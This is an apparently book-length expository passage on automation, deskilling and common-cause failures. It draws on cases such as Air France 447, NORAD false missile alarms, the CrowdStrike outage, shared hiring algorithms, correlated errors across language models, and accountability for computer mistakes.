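The autopilot alarm worked and the copilot announced within seconds that he had the controls, so inattention does not explain how the emergency began. Understanding what was happening was a much larger problem. The flight computers had detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent, but they displayed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and not the cause. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show a pilot where to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times. At one point the bars indicated that the nose should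 go up when it needed to go down. BEA thought the pilot might have been following them.

The captain was in the position Bainbridge had described. He walked in during an emergency, and his colleagues could tell him only that they had lost control and tried everything. By design, the stall warning cut out when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it kept stopping and starting while he tried to understand the situation.

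The copilots also lacked the skill of flying an airliner manually at high altitude, and they may never have had it, since neither had trained for it in flight. They had practised stalls in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning. The BEA wrote that training did not fill the gap left by "the non-existence of manual flying at high altitude". These pilots resembled the next generation of operators in Bainbridge's argument, who never learned to do by hand what the machine now does.

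BEA listed the inconsistent airspeeds first among the causes, followed by the inappropriate control inputs, the failure to use the right procedure and the failure to recognise the stall. To explain the crew's errors, it pointed to missing training, the pilots' shock and poor coordination, and the lack of a clear display of the airspeed problem. It also blamed safety reporting, which had failed to reveal that crews were not using the procedure. BEA did not name automation itself as the cause or conclude that years of using the autopilot had eroded the pilots' ability. Several of the faults it identified were in how people designed automation and prepared pilots for it. These faults support Bainbridge's general argument better than they support the popular story of forgotten skill.

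A comparison with other crews makes it harder to blame these particular pilots. BEA compared reports and statements from crews in 17 similar events and found that they rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the situation. But these crews survived, so their gaps in training did not always lead to disaster. Because crews who die cannot give statements, these accounts also cannot show how often such gaps would lead to disaster.

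### Doctors and programmers who use AI

Evidence about AI comes closer to the comparison that Bainbridge lacked. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland who used a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it.

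The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. If the patients in both periods were equally likely to have adenomas, the doctors missed them in about six more patients in every hundred after the system arrived.

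That condition matters because the study was observational. It had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. The decline was also surprisingly fast for a loss of skill, since each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They may instead have become used to the computer pointing things out and searched less carefully without it. They could probably recover from such a loss of attention much sooner than from a loss of skill, but the detection rate alone doesn't show which occurred.

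*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial on learning in which 52 programmers completed tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, the AI group scored 50 per cent on average and the other group 67 per cent. The AI group finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill programmers most need when they review code written by AI.

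Because the researchers assigned the assistant at random, their trial is better evidence of cause than the Polish study. But it was small and tested people soon after a single session, so it cannot show whether those who used the assistant would have caught up with more experience. It also measured how well people learned a new skill rather than whether they lost an existing one. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it, and keener learners may have asked for more explanations.

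### How much does the loss matter?

Losing a skill does little harm if people rarely need it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an autopilot needs help on one flight in 10,000. A practised crew mishandles one such emergency in 1,000, and an unpractised crew one in 100. The lost skill then causes nine extra accidents in every 10 million flights. If the autopilot prevents more than nine accidents over those flights, passengers are still safer with it.

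Some evidence supports this reply. Wiener and Curry credited a device that automatically warns pilots when they are too close to the ground with dramatically reducing crashes into the ground after the United States required it in 1974. People can also stay useful without being able to do the machine's job, as when American officers correctly doubted computer warnings of a Soviet missile attack. Often they need only stop the machine. Staff at Knight Capital, for example, needed to disconnect the trading system but did not need to trade 154 stocks by hand. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap.

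An aircraft at 35,000 feet has no such option. The reply also depends on how often the machine fails. Wiener and Curry suspected that moderately reliable equipment might be the most dangerous. Operators of very unreliable equipment expect failures and get plenty of practice handling them, while operators of very reliable equipment rarely need that practice. Moderately reliable equipment works well enough for operators to relax but fails often enough to catch them unprepared. The conjecture was plausible, but Wiener and Curry offered no measurements to support it.

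The obvious remedy is practice, and Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift or, if that was impractical, train on a simulator. Wiener and Curry found that many pilots already switched off the autopilot regularly to keep their skills. Trainers believed that copilots who did this before moving to a simpler aircraft regained their proficiency, but this again was the trainers' impression.

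What people practise matters as much as how often. The copilots of Air France 447 had trained for unreliable airspeed a few months before the accident. The displays produced no fault messages in that session but many on the night of the accident, and the copilots did not connect what they saw with the procedure. BEA argued that familiar exercises cannot prepare pilots for surprise, and recommended building surprise into training. Bainbridge had pointed out in 1983 that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of set responses. Air France added simulator sessions on high-altitude flight and stalls after the accident, but BEA gave no measurements of their effect.

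Rotating people between manual and automatic work should help for similar reasons, and Mackworth found that regular breaks kept his watchers alert. But the doctors in the Polish study were in effect already rotating, since they still did many examinations without AI, and their detection rate in those examinations fell. If AI caused the fall, working without it some of the time did not prevent it, at least when nobody had planned that work as practice.

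Better displays can restore operators' awareness more easily than training can restore their skill. After Air France 447, the BEA recommended studying a dedicated warning for when the computers detect a problem such as blocked probes, and a visual signal to accompany the stall warning. Either might have alerted the crew to what the aircraft's systems had already detected. But Bainbridge wondered how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they never had to think about it.

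An experiment with nearly a thousand school pupils in Turkey bears out her doubt. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave some pupils an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice. These pupils did 48 per cent better in the practice sessions than pupils without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without the chatbot. Other pupils had a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers. They did even better in the practice sessions, and the harm to exam results largely disappeared.

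## One fault that reaches many systems

An Airbus A330 has three sets of airspeed probes, so a crew can still fly safely when one set fails. On Air France 447, ice crystals probably blocked more than one set within the same minute, so the spare readings were no help. The bad readings then disconnected the autopilot and set off further failures.

One fault can do wide damage in two ways, and the accident involved both. In a *common-cause failure*, several systems fail at the same time because they share a fault, here a type of probe that ice could block. In a *cascade*, one part fails and makes the next one fail, as the bad readings did to the autopilot. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, made much the same distinction when he analysed why backup equipment can give less protection than engineers expect. Slack between parts can stop a cascade, but no amount of it would have protected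 three similar probes in the same cloud, which needed to be less alike.

### Failures that spread from part to part

The best-known theory of cascades comes from Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. His later summary, *Accidents, Normal*, attributes the danger to two properties of these systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling.

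Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. Perrow contrasts an assembly line with a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one. A jam halfway down the assembly line stops work, but everyone can see where it is. If the later stage of the chemical plant runs cool, the earlier stage runs cool too, and the operators may spend an hour looking for a fault in working equipment. Even parts with no functional connection can affect one another. Collins, in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, repeats Perrow's example of an aircraft fire involving a coffee maker. The crew could not dump fuel, landed 21,000 pounds overweight without landing flaps or reverse thrust, and ran off the end of the runway.

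Tight coupling means the link between parts leaves little time or slack to stop a failure from spreading. The chemical plant is tightly coupled if heat passes straight from one stage to the other and the process cannot be paused. A spare boiler would loosen the coupling. A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, since anyone can understand why it is failing even if nobody can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can stand in for a sick teacher and a committee can delay or reverse a dean's bad decision.

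Three Mile Island had both. The main pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but valves that workers had left closed blocked their water. Pressure rose in the reactor and opened a relief valve, which then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators believed the valve was shut because of a light on the control panel, but the light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Perrow counted four failures, three of which had happened before, and thought the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. But they happened together, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do. More than half the core melted. The rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

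Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, not because they are common. He doubted that better management could prevent them. A tightly coupled plant needs quick decisions from the centre, but if it is also complex, it needs people on the spot who are free to use their judgement, and an organisation can hardly provide both. He therefore recommended that the most dangerous systems be completely redesigned, scaled down or abandoned.

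The theory covers fewer disasters than its fame suggests. Perrow himself excluded Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, all of which he blamed on large, avoidable mistakes. The theory is also hard to refute, because an accident seems to confirm it and decades without one are consistent with its claim that such accidents are rare.

### Missiles that were not there

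Perrow classed weapon systems as complex and tightly coupled, so the false alarms in America's missile warning system are a useful test. NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, collected data from satellites that detected the heat of missile engines and from radars that tracked the missiles. Its computers analysed the data and sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre, its alternate in Maryland, and the command post of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers.

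The designers had included a cross-check. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) report in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the satellites and the newest submarine-missile radar also sent their data directly to all four posts. Staff at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with the sensor data.

On 9 November 1979 a test simulation of a mass attack got into NORAD's live computers and appeared on screens there, at SAC and at the Pentagon. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though without the president aboard. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to a headline on a later National Security Archive collection.

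*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) passed up through the White House the reassuring account that Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, gave President Carter. Within a minute, staff at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

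Six minutes left little margin. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that the president would have had between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. In his account, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, learned in a call that the alarm was false one minute before he meant to wake Carter. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979, but its hour would also fit the alarm of 3 June 1980, which began at 2:26 a.m.

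A faulty 46-cent chip caused that alarm. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other posts to check that the lines were working. Each message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip was in the machine that prepared these messages, and it began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

SAC's screen showed two missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Staff telephoned NORAD, where nobody saw anything wrong because NORAD's screens received their data by another route. SAC still sent its crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The Secretary of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a second memorandum to Carter, explains that SAC took this precaution even when it knew the data was ambiguous, so that the aircraft could escape if the attack was real. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen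 showed 200 missiles. Soon afterwards it showed 220, all supposedly landed.

By then the officers at every post were convinced that the data was wrong. The Pentagon's duty officer called a "threat assessment conference". Hart and Goldwater say he did this partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under the procedures for such a conference, the Pacific Command had to prepare its airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no attack was under way.

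NORAD kept its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the chip produced another false attack warning. Engineers had installed a program to catch the error, but it failed, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

Perrow's theory explains the June alarms well. The failed chip was an ordinary component failure, and it would have done little harm if the test messages had looked different from real warnings or if NORAD had been able to see what it was sending. There was presumably a sensible reason for each arrangement, but nobody foresaw their combined effect. The Pacific Command's aircraft is an even better example, because it took off as a result of a meeting called to calm people down.

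Tight coupling is harder to find. The procedures for saving bombers were tightly coupled, but several human decisions separated them from any order to attack. The final stage, a conference including the president, had never taken place. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war.

The most important safeguard was the sensors' data, which did not pass through NORAD's computers. The other posts' screens were a weaker check because they all showed messages from NORAD. In June they disagreed only because the chip inserted 2s at random. In November they had all shown the same simulated attack, designed to resemble a real one. If NORAD's computers had been the only source of warning, agreement among four command posts would have looked like strong evidence of an attack.

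### The high-reliability reply

Some researchers thought Perrow was too pessimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others had studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, where people do dangerous work for years with very few accidents, and they attributed this to good organisation. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the practices they recommend. Leaders put safety first, build in duplicate channels and let the people closest to a problem respond to it. Staff train constantly and learn from near misses.

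NORAD's record partly supports these researchers. From the beginning of 1979 to June 1980, its staff held 3,703 routine conferences about harmless events, nearly seven a day, so they had the regular practice in handling false signals that Bainbridge thought operators of reliable systems lacked. They also learned something from the November incident, since no fighters took off in June. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO reported that a separate $16 million test facility should keep test data from reaching the live system again. NORAD also changed the format of its line-check messages and added a screen showing what it sent to the other posts. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the sensors' data before alerting the crews.

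Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, answered the high-reliability researchers in 1993. He tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces and concluded that Perrow's explained them better. Few organisations have stronger reasons to be careful, so nuclear forces should have been an easy case for the high-reliability theory. But Sagan found that the interests of the groups involved often prevented them from learning. Officials blamed the false alarms on a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than on the design of the command system. The wrong tape had not been established as a cause. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the November failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

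Sagan also thought luck had made the safeguards look better than they were, because the false alarms came at fairly quiet moments. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, the sensors would have detected real launches, and during a crisis officers might have been more willing to believe the alarm.

His most original argument was that safeguards can cause accidents. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) applied it to guards at nuclear sites. An extra guard may introduce a fault that defeats all the others, for example by being a thief. Each guard may pay less attention because others are watching. The site's managers may take more risks because they feel well protected. The June alarms illustrate the general point, because the messages that carried the false 2s existed only to check that the lines were working.

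Yellman replied that an earlier article in the same journal had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. The NORAD evidence does not support a general case against redundancy, because a backup that received its data by a separate route exposed both false attacks. The high-reliability researchers can fairly cite that success, but some evidence also supports Sagan's doubts about learning. After the false attack in November, Brown told Carter that the system corrected its errors before they could cascade dangerously. After the one in June, he wrote that his confidence in the computers had weakened further and that the situation was very serious. In 1985 GAO found that the false reports were continuing.

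Neither theory predicts how many near misses to expect, so counting them cannot settle the dispute. It is more useful to ask whether the fault that makes the system fail would also make each safeguard fail.

### Ten employers and one system

A common-cause failure can do harm even if the shared system makes no more mistakes than the separate systems it replaces. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them.

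Suppose ten employers each have a one in ten chance of mistakenly rejecting a particular applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same system with the same settings, the applicant gets the same answer everywhere, so the chance is one in ten.

| Wrong rejections per applicant | People, ten independent systems | People, one shared system |
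|---|---|---|
| None | 349 | 900 |
| One | 387 | 0 |
| Two | 194 | 0 |
| Three to nine | 70 | 0 |
| All ten | Practically 0 | 100 |

The average number of wrong rejections is the same in both cases. With independent systems it is 10 × 0.1, or one per applicant. With the shared system, 100 of the 1,000 applicants are wrongly rejected ten times each, which also averages one per applicant. Most applicants are better off with the shared system, since 900 of them are never wrongly rejected, compared with 349 under independent systems.

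Amplification, calculated as *h* × *n*, would therefore be zero, because the number of wrong acts has not changed. But that formula assumes that every wrong act does the same harm. Someone whom one employer wrongly rejects can take a job with another, so the first rejection may do her very little harm, but the tenth ends her career. Sharing a system concentrates the same number of mistakes on people who have no alternative left.

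Two systems are enough to prevent most of this if their mistakes are independent. If five employers use one system and five use the other, the chance of rejection by all ten falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, so ten people are shut out instead of 100. But the mistakes of two products may not be independent, even if the products come from different companies.

### The CrowdStrike update

The same reasoning applies when mistakes happen on the same day rather than to the same person. Passengers can switch airlines if one airline's computers fail, but not if several airlines' computers fail together. Several did on 19 July 2024 because of a file from CrowdStrike, an American security company whose Falcon software monitors customers' computers for signs of attack.

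CrowdStrike explained the fault in an analysis published that August. Falcon frequently received small files describing new kinds of suspicious behaviour. One type of file could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the part of Falcon that used it supplied only 20. The defect did no harm at first, because earlier files accepted any value for the twenty-first item, so Falcon never tried to read it. The new file required a particular value. Falcon tried to read the missing item, accessed memory it should not have, and crashed. Because Falcon ran in the most privileged part of Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

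CrowdStrike had a program that checked such files before release, but it was also written on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 items, so it approved the file. The Army's codes for radioactive stock had failed in much the same way.

The company sent the file to its customers at 04:09 Coordinated Universal Time and withdrew it 78 minutes later. It did not use staged releases for files of this kind until after the incident. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, less than 1 per cent of the total. Many belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters, since organisations that cannot tolerate interruptions are more likely to buy strong protection.

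Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others crashed whenever they restarted, so they could not download a correction. Typically a technician had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand, often after finding a long recovery key for the encrypted disk. At 15 minutes each, repairing 8.5 million computers this way would take more than two million hours. Some computers recovered after repeated restarts, and Microsoft released a repair tool. CrowdStrike said that 97 per cent of its Windows installations were working again by 25 July.

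The losses are less certain than the fault. Parametrix, which models such failures for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, put its own loss at $500 million and sued CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike blamed Delta's ageing systems and slow response, arguing that other airlines had recovered much sooner. A court may have to divide the responsibility, but technically both companies were partly right. The crashes had a common cause, but much of Delta's trouble was a cascade in which its crew-tracking software fell behind as cancellations mounted, so the airline had aircraft and crews but could not match them.

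### Shared hiring systems

Real cases resemble the example of the ten employers. According to a figure cited in *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), more than 60 per cent of the Fortune 100, America's 100 largest companies by revenue, use the same résumé-screening service, as do eight of the ten largest federal agencies. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) discusses Kyle Behm, a job applicant whom one firm after another rejected. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected signs of his mental health condition and marked him down.

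Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers *algorithmic monoculture*, after farming a single crop that one disease can destroy. It may be unfair to people like Behm, and *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that it can also lower the average quality of the people hired, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement and nothing unusual happens.

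In a small example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, one firm after the other. Only one candidate is strong. An algorithm ranks her first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and third 20 per cent. A human recruiter ranks her first only 50 per cent of the time, second 25 per cent and third 25 per cent.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on the same list, which include the strong candidate 80 per cent of the time. If each firm has its own recruiter, the first firm hires her 50 per cent of the time. When it misses her, it hires one of the weak candidates, and the second recruiter then has a 62.5 per cent chance of preferring her to the remaining one. One of the two firms therefore hires her 50 + (50 × 0.625), or just over 81 per cent of the time. Each recruiter is a worse judge than the algorithm, but together they hire her slightly more often because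 the second can correct the first one's mistake, while the algorithm's second name comes from the same ranking that produced its mistake.

The firms may still choose the algorithm. Suppose neither knows which will hire first. If one firm uses the algorithm, the other has a 40 per cent chance of getting the strong candidate by using it too, but only 37.5 per cent with a recruiter. If one firm uses a recruiter, the other still does better with the algorithm. Each firm therefore has good reason to choose the algorithm, but the two together do worse as a result. This disadvantage disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough.

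In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) studied applicants rather than firms. They used the term *outcome homogenisation* for when the same people get bad results from every system, and proposed that it increases when systems share components, such as training data or an underlying model. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably increased homogenisation. Sharing an underlying model only sometimes did, depending on how developers adapted it to each task, so two employers with the same supplier may reject different people.

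Records of real applications suggest that this caution is justified. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined employers that used pymetrics, a supplier of hiring assessments. Among people who made four applications, 10 per cent were rejected every time. This proves nothing by itself, since four employers that each rejected 56 per cent of applicants at random would produce about the same figure. The researchers therefore compared the real rate with a baseline that kept each firm's rejection rate the same but replaced one person's applications to several firms with applications from different people, chosen at random. They found employers that shared a model, but very few people had applied to more than one of them, so the sharing had a limited effect in this dataset.

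A further objection is that rejections matter less than how many people get jobs. If ten employers have 500 vacancies and fill them all, 500 people are hired whether or not the employers share a system. When the system wrongly rejects one person, someone else gets the job. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* therefore focuses on which candidates end up with jobs. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) cites a model in which a shared algorithm made firms worse off but could make applicants better off on average. A better average would do little for someone in Behm's position. The objection is also weaker for things that are not in fixed supply, such as loans, because a bank that wrongly refuses one applicant need not lend the money to another.

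### Different models, the same mistake

Buying AI models from different companies helps employers avoid this problem only if the models make different mistakes. Several recent studies suggest that they often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Two models picking at random from three wrong options would agree a third of the time. In one set of test results, the models agreed 60 per cent of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between the more accurate models. A firm that buys the two best models may therefore get two that make unusually similar mistakes.

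Part of this has less worrying explanations. Accurate models make few mistakes on easy questions, so their remaining mistakes tend to be on questions with a very tempting wrong answer. Also, if the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will be counted as sharing an error. The paper acknowledges that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that better models may be more likely to choose them.

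*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three competing companies, estimated the probability of events in 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made almost no difference to the models' correlation.

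A high correlation makes a second opinion less useful. If three forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation *r*, the error in their average forecast has (1 + 2*r*)/3 times the variance of a single forecaster's error. This is 47 per cent for people, at *r* = 0.2, and 85 per cent for the models, at *r* = 0.77.

The comparison with people is rough, because the human figures come from an earlier study. Forecasters' errors also tend to be correlated regardless of how they think, because when something unlikely happens, everyone who sensibly thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction. A fair test would give people and models the same questions.

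*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that correlated errors weaken a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right on more than 99 per cent of questions. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the vote gave no way of telling which one.

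None of these figures distinguishes a weakness that models share from a question that would mislead almost anyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to tell them apart. Each model answers every question five times, which gives 25 pairings of answers per question for any two models. Suppose one model is wrong three times and the other twice. Both are wrong in six pairings, and at least one is wrong in 19. If all the wrong answers are the same, the agreement score is 6/19, or 32 per cent. The method compares this score with an expected one, based partly on how often the other models' wrong answers to the same question match. A wrong option that misleads every model raises both scores, so agreement above the expected level suggests that the two models have something in common.

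Correlated errors also make AI models less reliable at checking each other's work, a practice that the software company studied by He and colleagues had come to rely on heavily. If both models make the same wrong assumption, the reviewing model may approve the fault that the assumption caused. CrowdStrike's checker approved a fault in this way, though the mistake was much simpler. However, the published correlations come from exam questions and forecasts, and they may not be as high for faults in code.

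### When sharing is worth it

A shared system can be much easier to test. If it takes a random sample of 3,000 cases to expose a rare fault, ten employers with ten different systems would have to examine 30,000 cases in total. With a shared system, they could examine 3,000 and share the cost, or examine 30,000 and find much rarer faults. Once someone finds a fault, the supplier can repair it for everybody, as the Navy eventually did with its demand file. CrowdStrike's fast updates also had a good purpose, because customers have no protection against an attack until they receive the file that describes it.

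Suppose better testing halves the shared hiring system's error rate, from 10 to 5 per cent. Wrong rejections among the 1,000 applicants then fall from 1,000 to 500. But all ten employers still wrongly reject the same 50 people, whereas ten independent, less accurate systems would almost certainly not have shut anyone out of all ten. When mistakes are small and easy to reverse, such as a slightly wrong wage, the lower total probably matters more. When a mistake could end a career or close a hospital, it may be worth keeping a less accurate alternative that fails at different times or rejects different people.

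The alternative has to differ from the original system, and changing brands does not guarantee that. Judging by the Colombian test, a lawyer would have done better to consult the best model alone than to take a vote among fifteen, and better still to check the answer against the statutes.

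## Who corrects a computer's mistake and who answers for it

A computer's mistake can go uncorrected for months after everyone agrees it is a mistake. Suppose the firm finally notices that it has overpaid its storeman by $1,400. Someone has to change the 21 in his record back to 12. The firm may also want to know whose mistake it was, and it must decide whether the storeman has to repay money he has probably spent.

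*Correction* means fixing the wrong record or action. *Responsibility* is about whose act it was, and *liability* is about who must pay for the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and so neglect other things responsible people owe, such as an explanation. A firm can correct a record without explaining the mistake, or pay compensation and leave the fault unfixed.

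### Getting a wrong bill corrected

In *Consumer difficulties with computerized transactions* (1979), Theodor Sterling surveyed customers' experience of computer errors. About 40 per cent of people or households that had average contacts with different types of accounts encountered at least one error a year. Billing accounted for 80 per cent of the errors. People who tried to get errors corrected often had difficulty, and some failed.

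The 40 per cent is compatible with quite accurate computers. Suppose a household has ten accounts that each send a monthly bill, or 120 bills a year. If errors occur at random, an error rate of about one bill in 235 gives the household a 40 per cent chance of receiving at least one wrong bill in a year. Over five years the chance rises to 92 per cent, so almost every household would have received one. This may help explain why the joke was so popular, but it doesn't show that clerks had sent fewer wrong bills. Sterling thought that most systems might be adequate, and was more concerned about very large linked systems, such as those for transferring money electronically.

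*Brave New World of Computer Billing*, a Los Angeles Times staff writer's 1985 account of buying an air conditioner, shows how hard it can be to get a computer's mistake corrected. He ordered the air conditioner from a chain's catalogue for about $480, including delivery and installation. The catalogue ran out of stock, so he ordered the same model from one of the chain's shops for about $520, then cancelled that order when the catalogue found more. The chain billed him for more than $500 before delivering anything, and he paid. The next bill left out his payment and added interest. He complained, and after the air conditioner arrived he got a bill for two of them, with two installations and more interest, for over $1,000.

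The cancelled order seems to have stayed in the chain's records, since the first bill is closer to $520 than to $480 and the two orders together come to $1,000. If so, the chain had the same kind of fault as the Navy, whose computer kept counting orders that units had cancelled. A clerk who could see both orders and delete one might have fixed the mistake in a minute. The clerk the customer reached could only apologise, and said the department had too many complaints to answer all its mail. He wrote to the company's president and had received no reply when he published the story.

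### A right to contest the record

*Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a 1973 report by a committee advising the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), attributed wrong bills partly to the cost of computers. A manager who had paid for an expensive computer wanted to spread the cost over as much work as possible and to economise on any service that did not help the system run. Answering complaints is presumably such a service. The committee also pointed out that a clerk could write a note about an unusual case on a paper record, while a computer record usually had room only for what its designer had planned.

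The committee proposed a legal code for every automated system that held personal data, in business and government. People would be able to find out what a record contained and how an organisation used it, contest its accuracy and have it corrected. If the organisation disagreed, it would have to note the person's claim and include it whenever it passed on the disputed data. Each organisation would also have to publish the name and address of one person immediately responsible for the system. Anyone harmed by a breach of the code could sue for damages, including punitive damages, and, if they won, recover reasonable legal fees.

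One of the committee's cases shows how an organisation can shift the work of correcting a mistake onto the victim. The National Driver Register helped states discover whether an applicant for a driving licence had lost one elsewhere. Its computer produced about 5,000 possible matches a day, which staff reduced to about 500 probable ones. Roughly a quarter of those, or 125 a day, were wrong. States were supposed to treat a match only as a reason to make enquiries, but at least one made applicants prove that they had no such record. If the other states had done the same, about 31,000 people would have had to clear their names in a year of 250 working days.

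Even a successful correction may not reach everyone who saw the mistake. The FBI's national crime database held arrest records that police forces supplied. If a court later acquitted someone, the police could add the result, but an employer who had already seen the arrest record might never hear of it. The committee concluded that a correction could be guaranteed to reach every copy only if the system recorded everyone who had seen the original.

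Creative Computing (1976) reported that separate studies in the United States, England and Canada all recommended rights of access and correction. But the US Privacy Act of 1974 was narrower than the committee's code. Under the provisions quoted in EDP Analyzer (1976), federal agencies had to keep records accurate enough for fair decisions and could be sued for "willful or intentional" violations. Mistyping a code is not normally willful or intentional, so someone harmed by such a mistake might get the record corrected but receive no compensation.

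A right to correct data also helps little when the data is accurate but the rule is bad. In the earlier Robodebt example, the student's annual income was correct, and the mistake was averaging it. She would have needed to challenge the method, which requires someone who knows the method and can change it.

### Programs that nobody understands

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had sat on the HEW committee, doubted that such a person always existed. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that many large programs had no author in the ordinary sense. Teams of programmers had built them piece by piece over years, and many of those programmers had since left. Nobody who remained understood the whole program, so nobody could state all the rules it used to reach a decision.

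Weizenbaum thought this made the rules hard to change as well as hard to know. If nobody understands how the parts of a program depend on one another, a substantial change may stop it working. Its owner therefore adds to the program without altering the existing parts, and the organisation relies on it more each year, so people end up enforcing rules that nobody can explain or dares to remove.

The HEW committee had found a case that fits this argument. A computer centre in France paid family allowances to 700,000 families in the Paris area. When the government changed the rates for non-working wives, young people and the disabled, the system fell into confusion and staff failed to sort it out. The centre had to go back to working by hand to clear the backlog of emergency payments. The committee remarked that offices run by people can be rigid too, but that a manager can usually change their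 procedures by issuing a new rule.

Still, people can answer for a decision without understanding every line of the program behind it. A manager can test the program on cases where he knows the right answer, check samples of what it does, and stop it when it goes wrong. If he does none of these, his ignorance is a reason to blame him, and Weizenbaum would not have accepted it as an excuse. He insisted that people choose to build and rely on such systems, and he objected that the idea of technology developing by itself lets everyone avoid responsibility. His argument therefore explains why correction is slow better than it shows that nobody is responsible.

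### Four ways to avoid blame

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum asked why people so often escape blame for harm that involves computers. She described four barriers to accountability and revisited them with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022).

The barrier of "many hands" is that when many people contribute to an outcome, as several did to the storeman's cheque, it is hard to say which of them is to blame. An organisation can still be held responsible, as when the SEC fined Knight Capital without having to divide the blame among its technicians and programmers. But when only the firm answers for a mistake, each person in it may have less reason to be careful.

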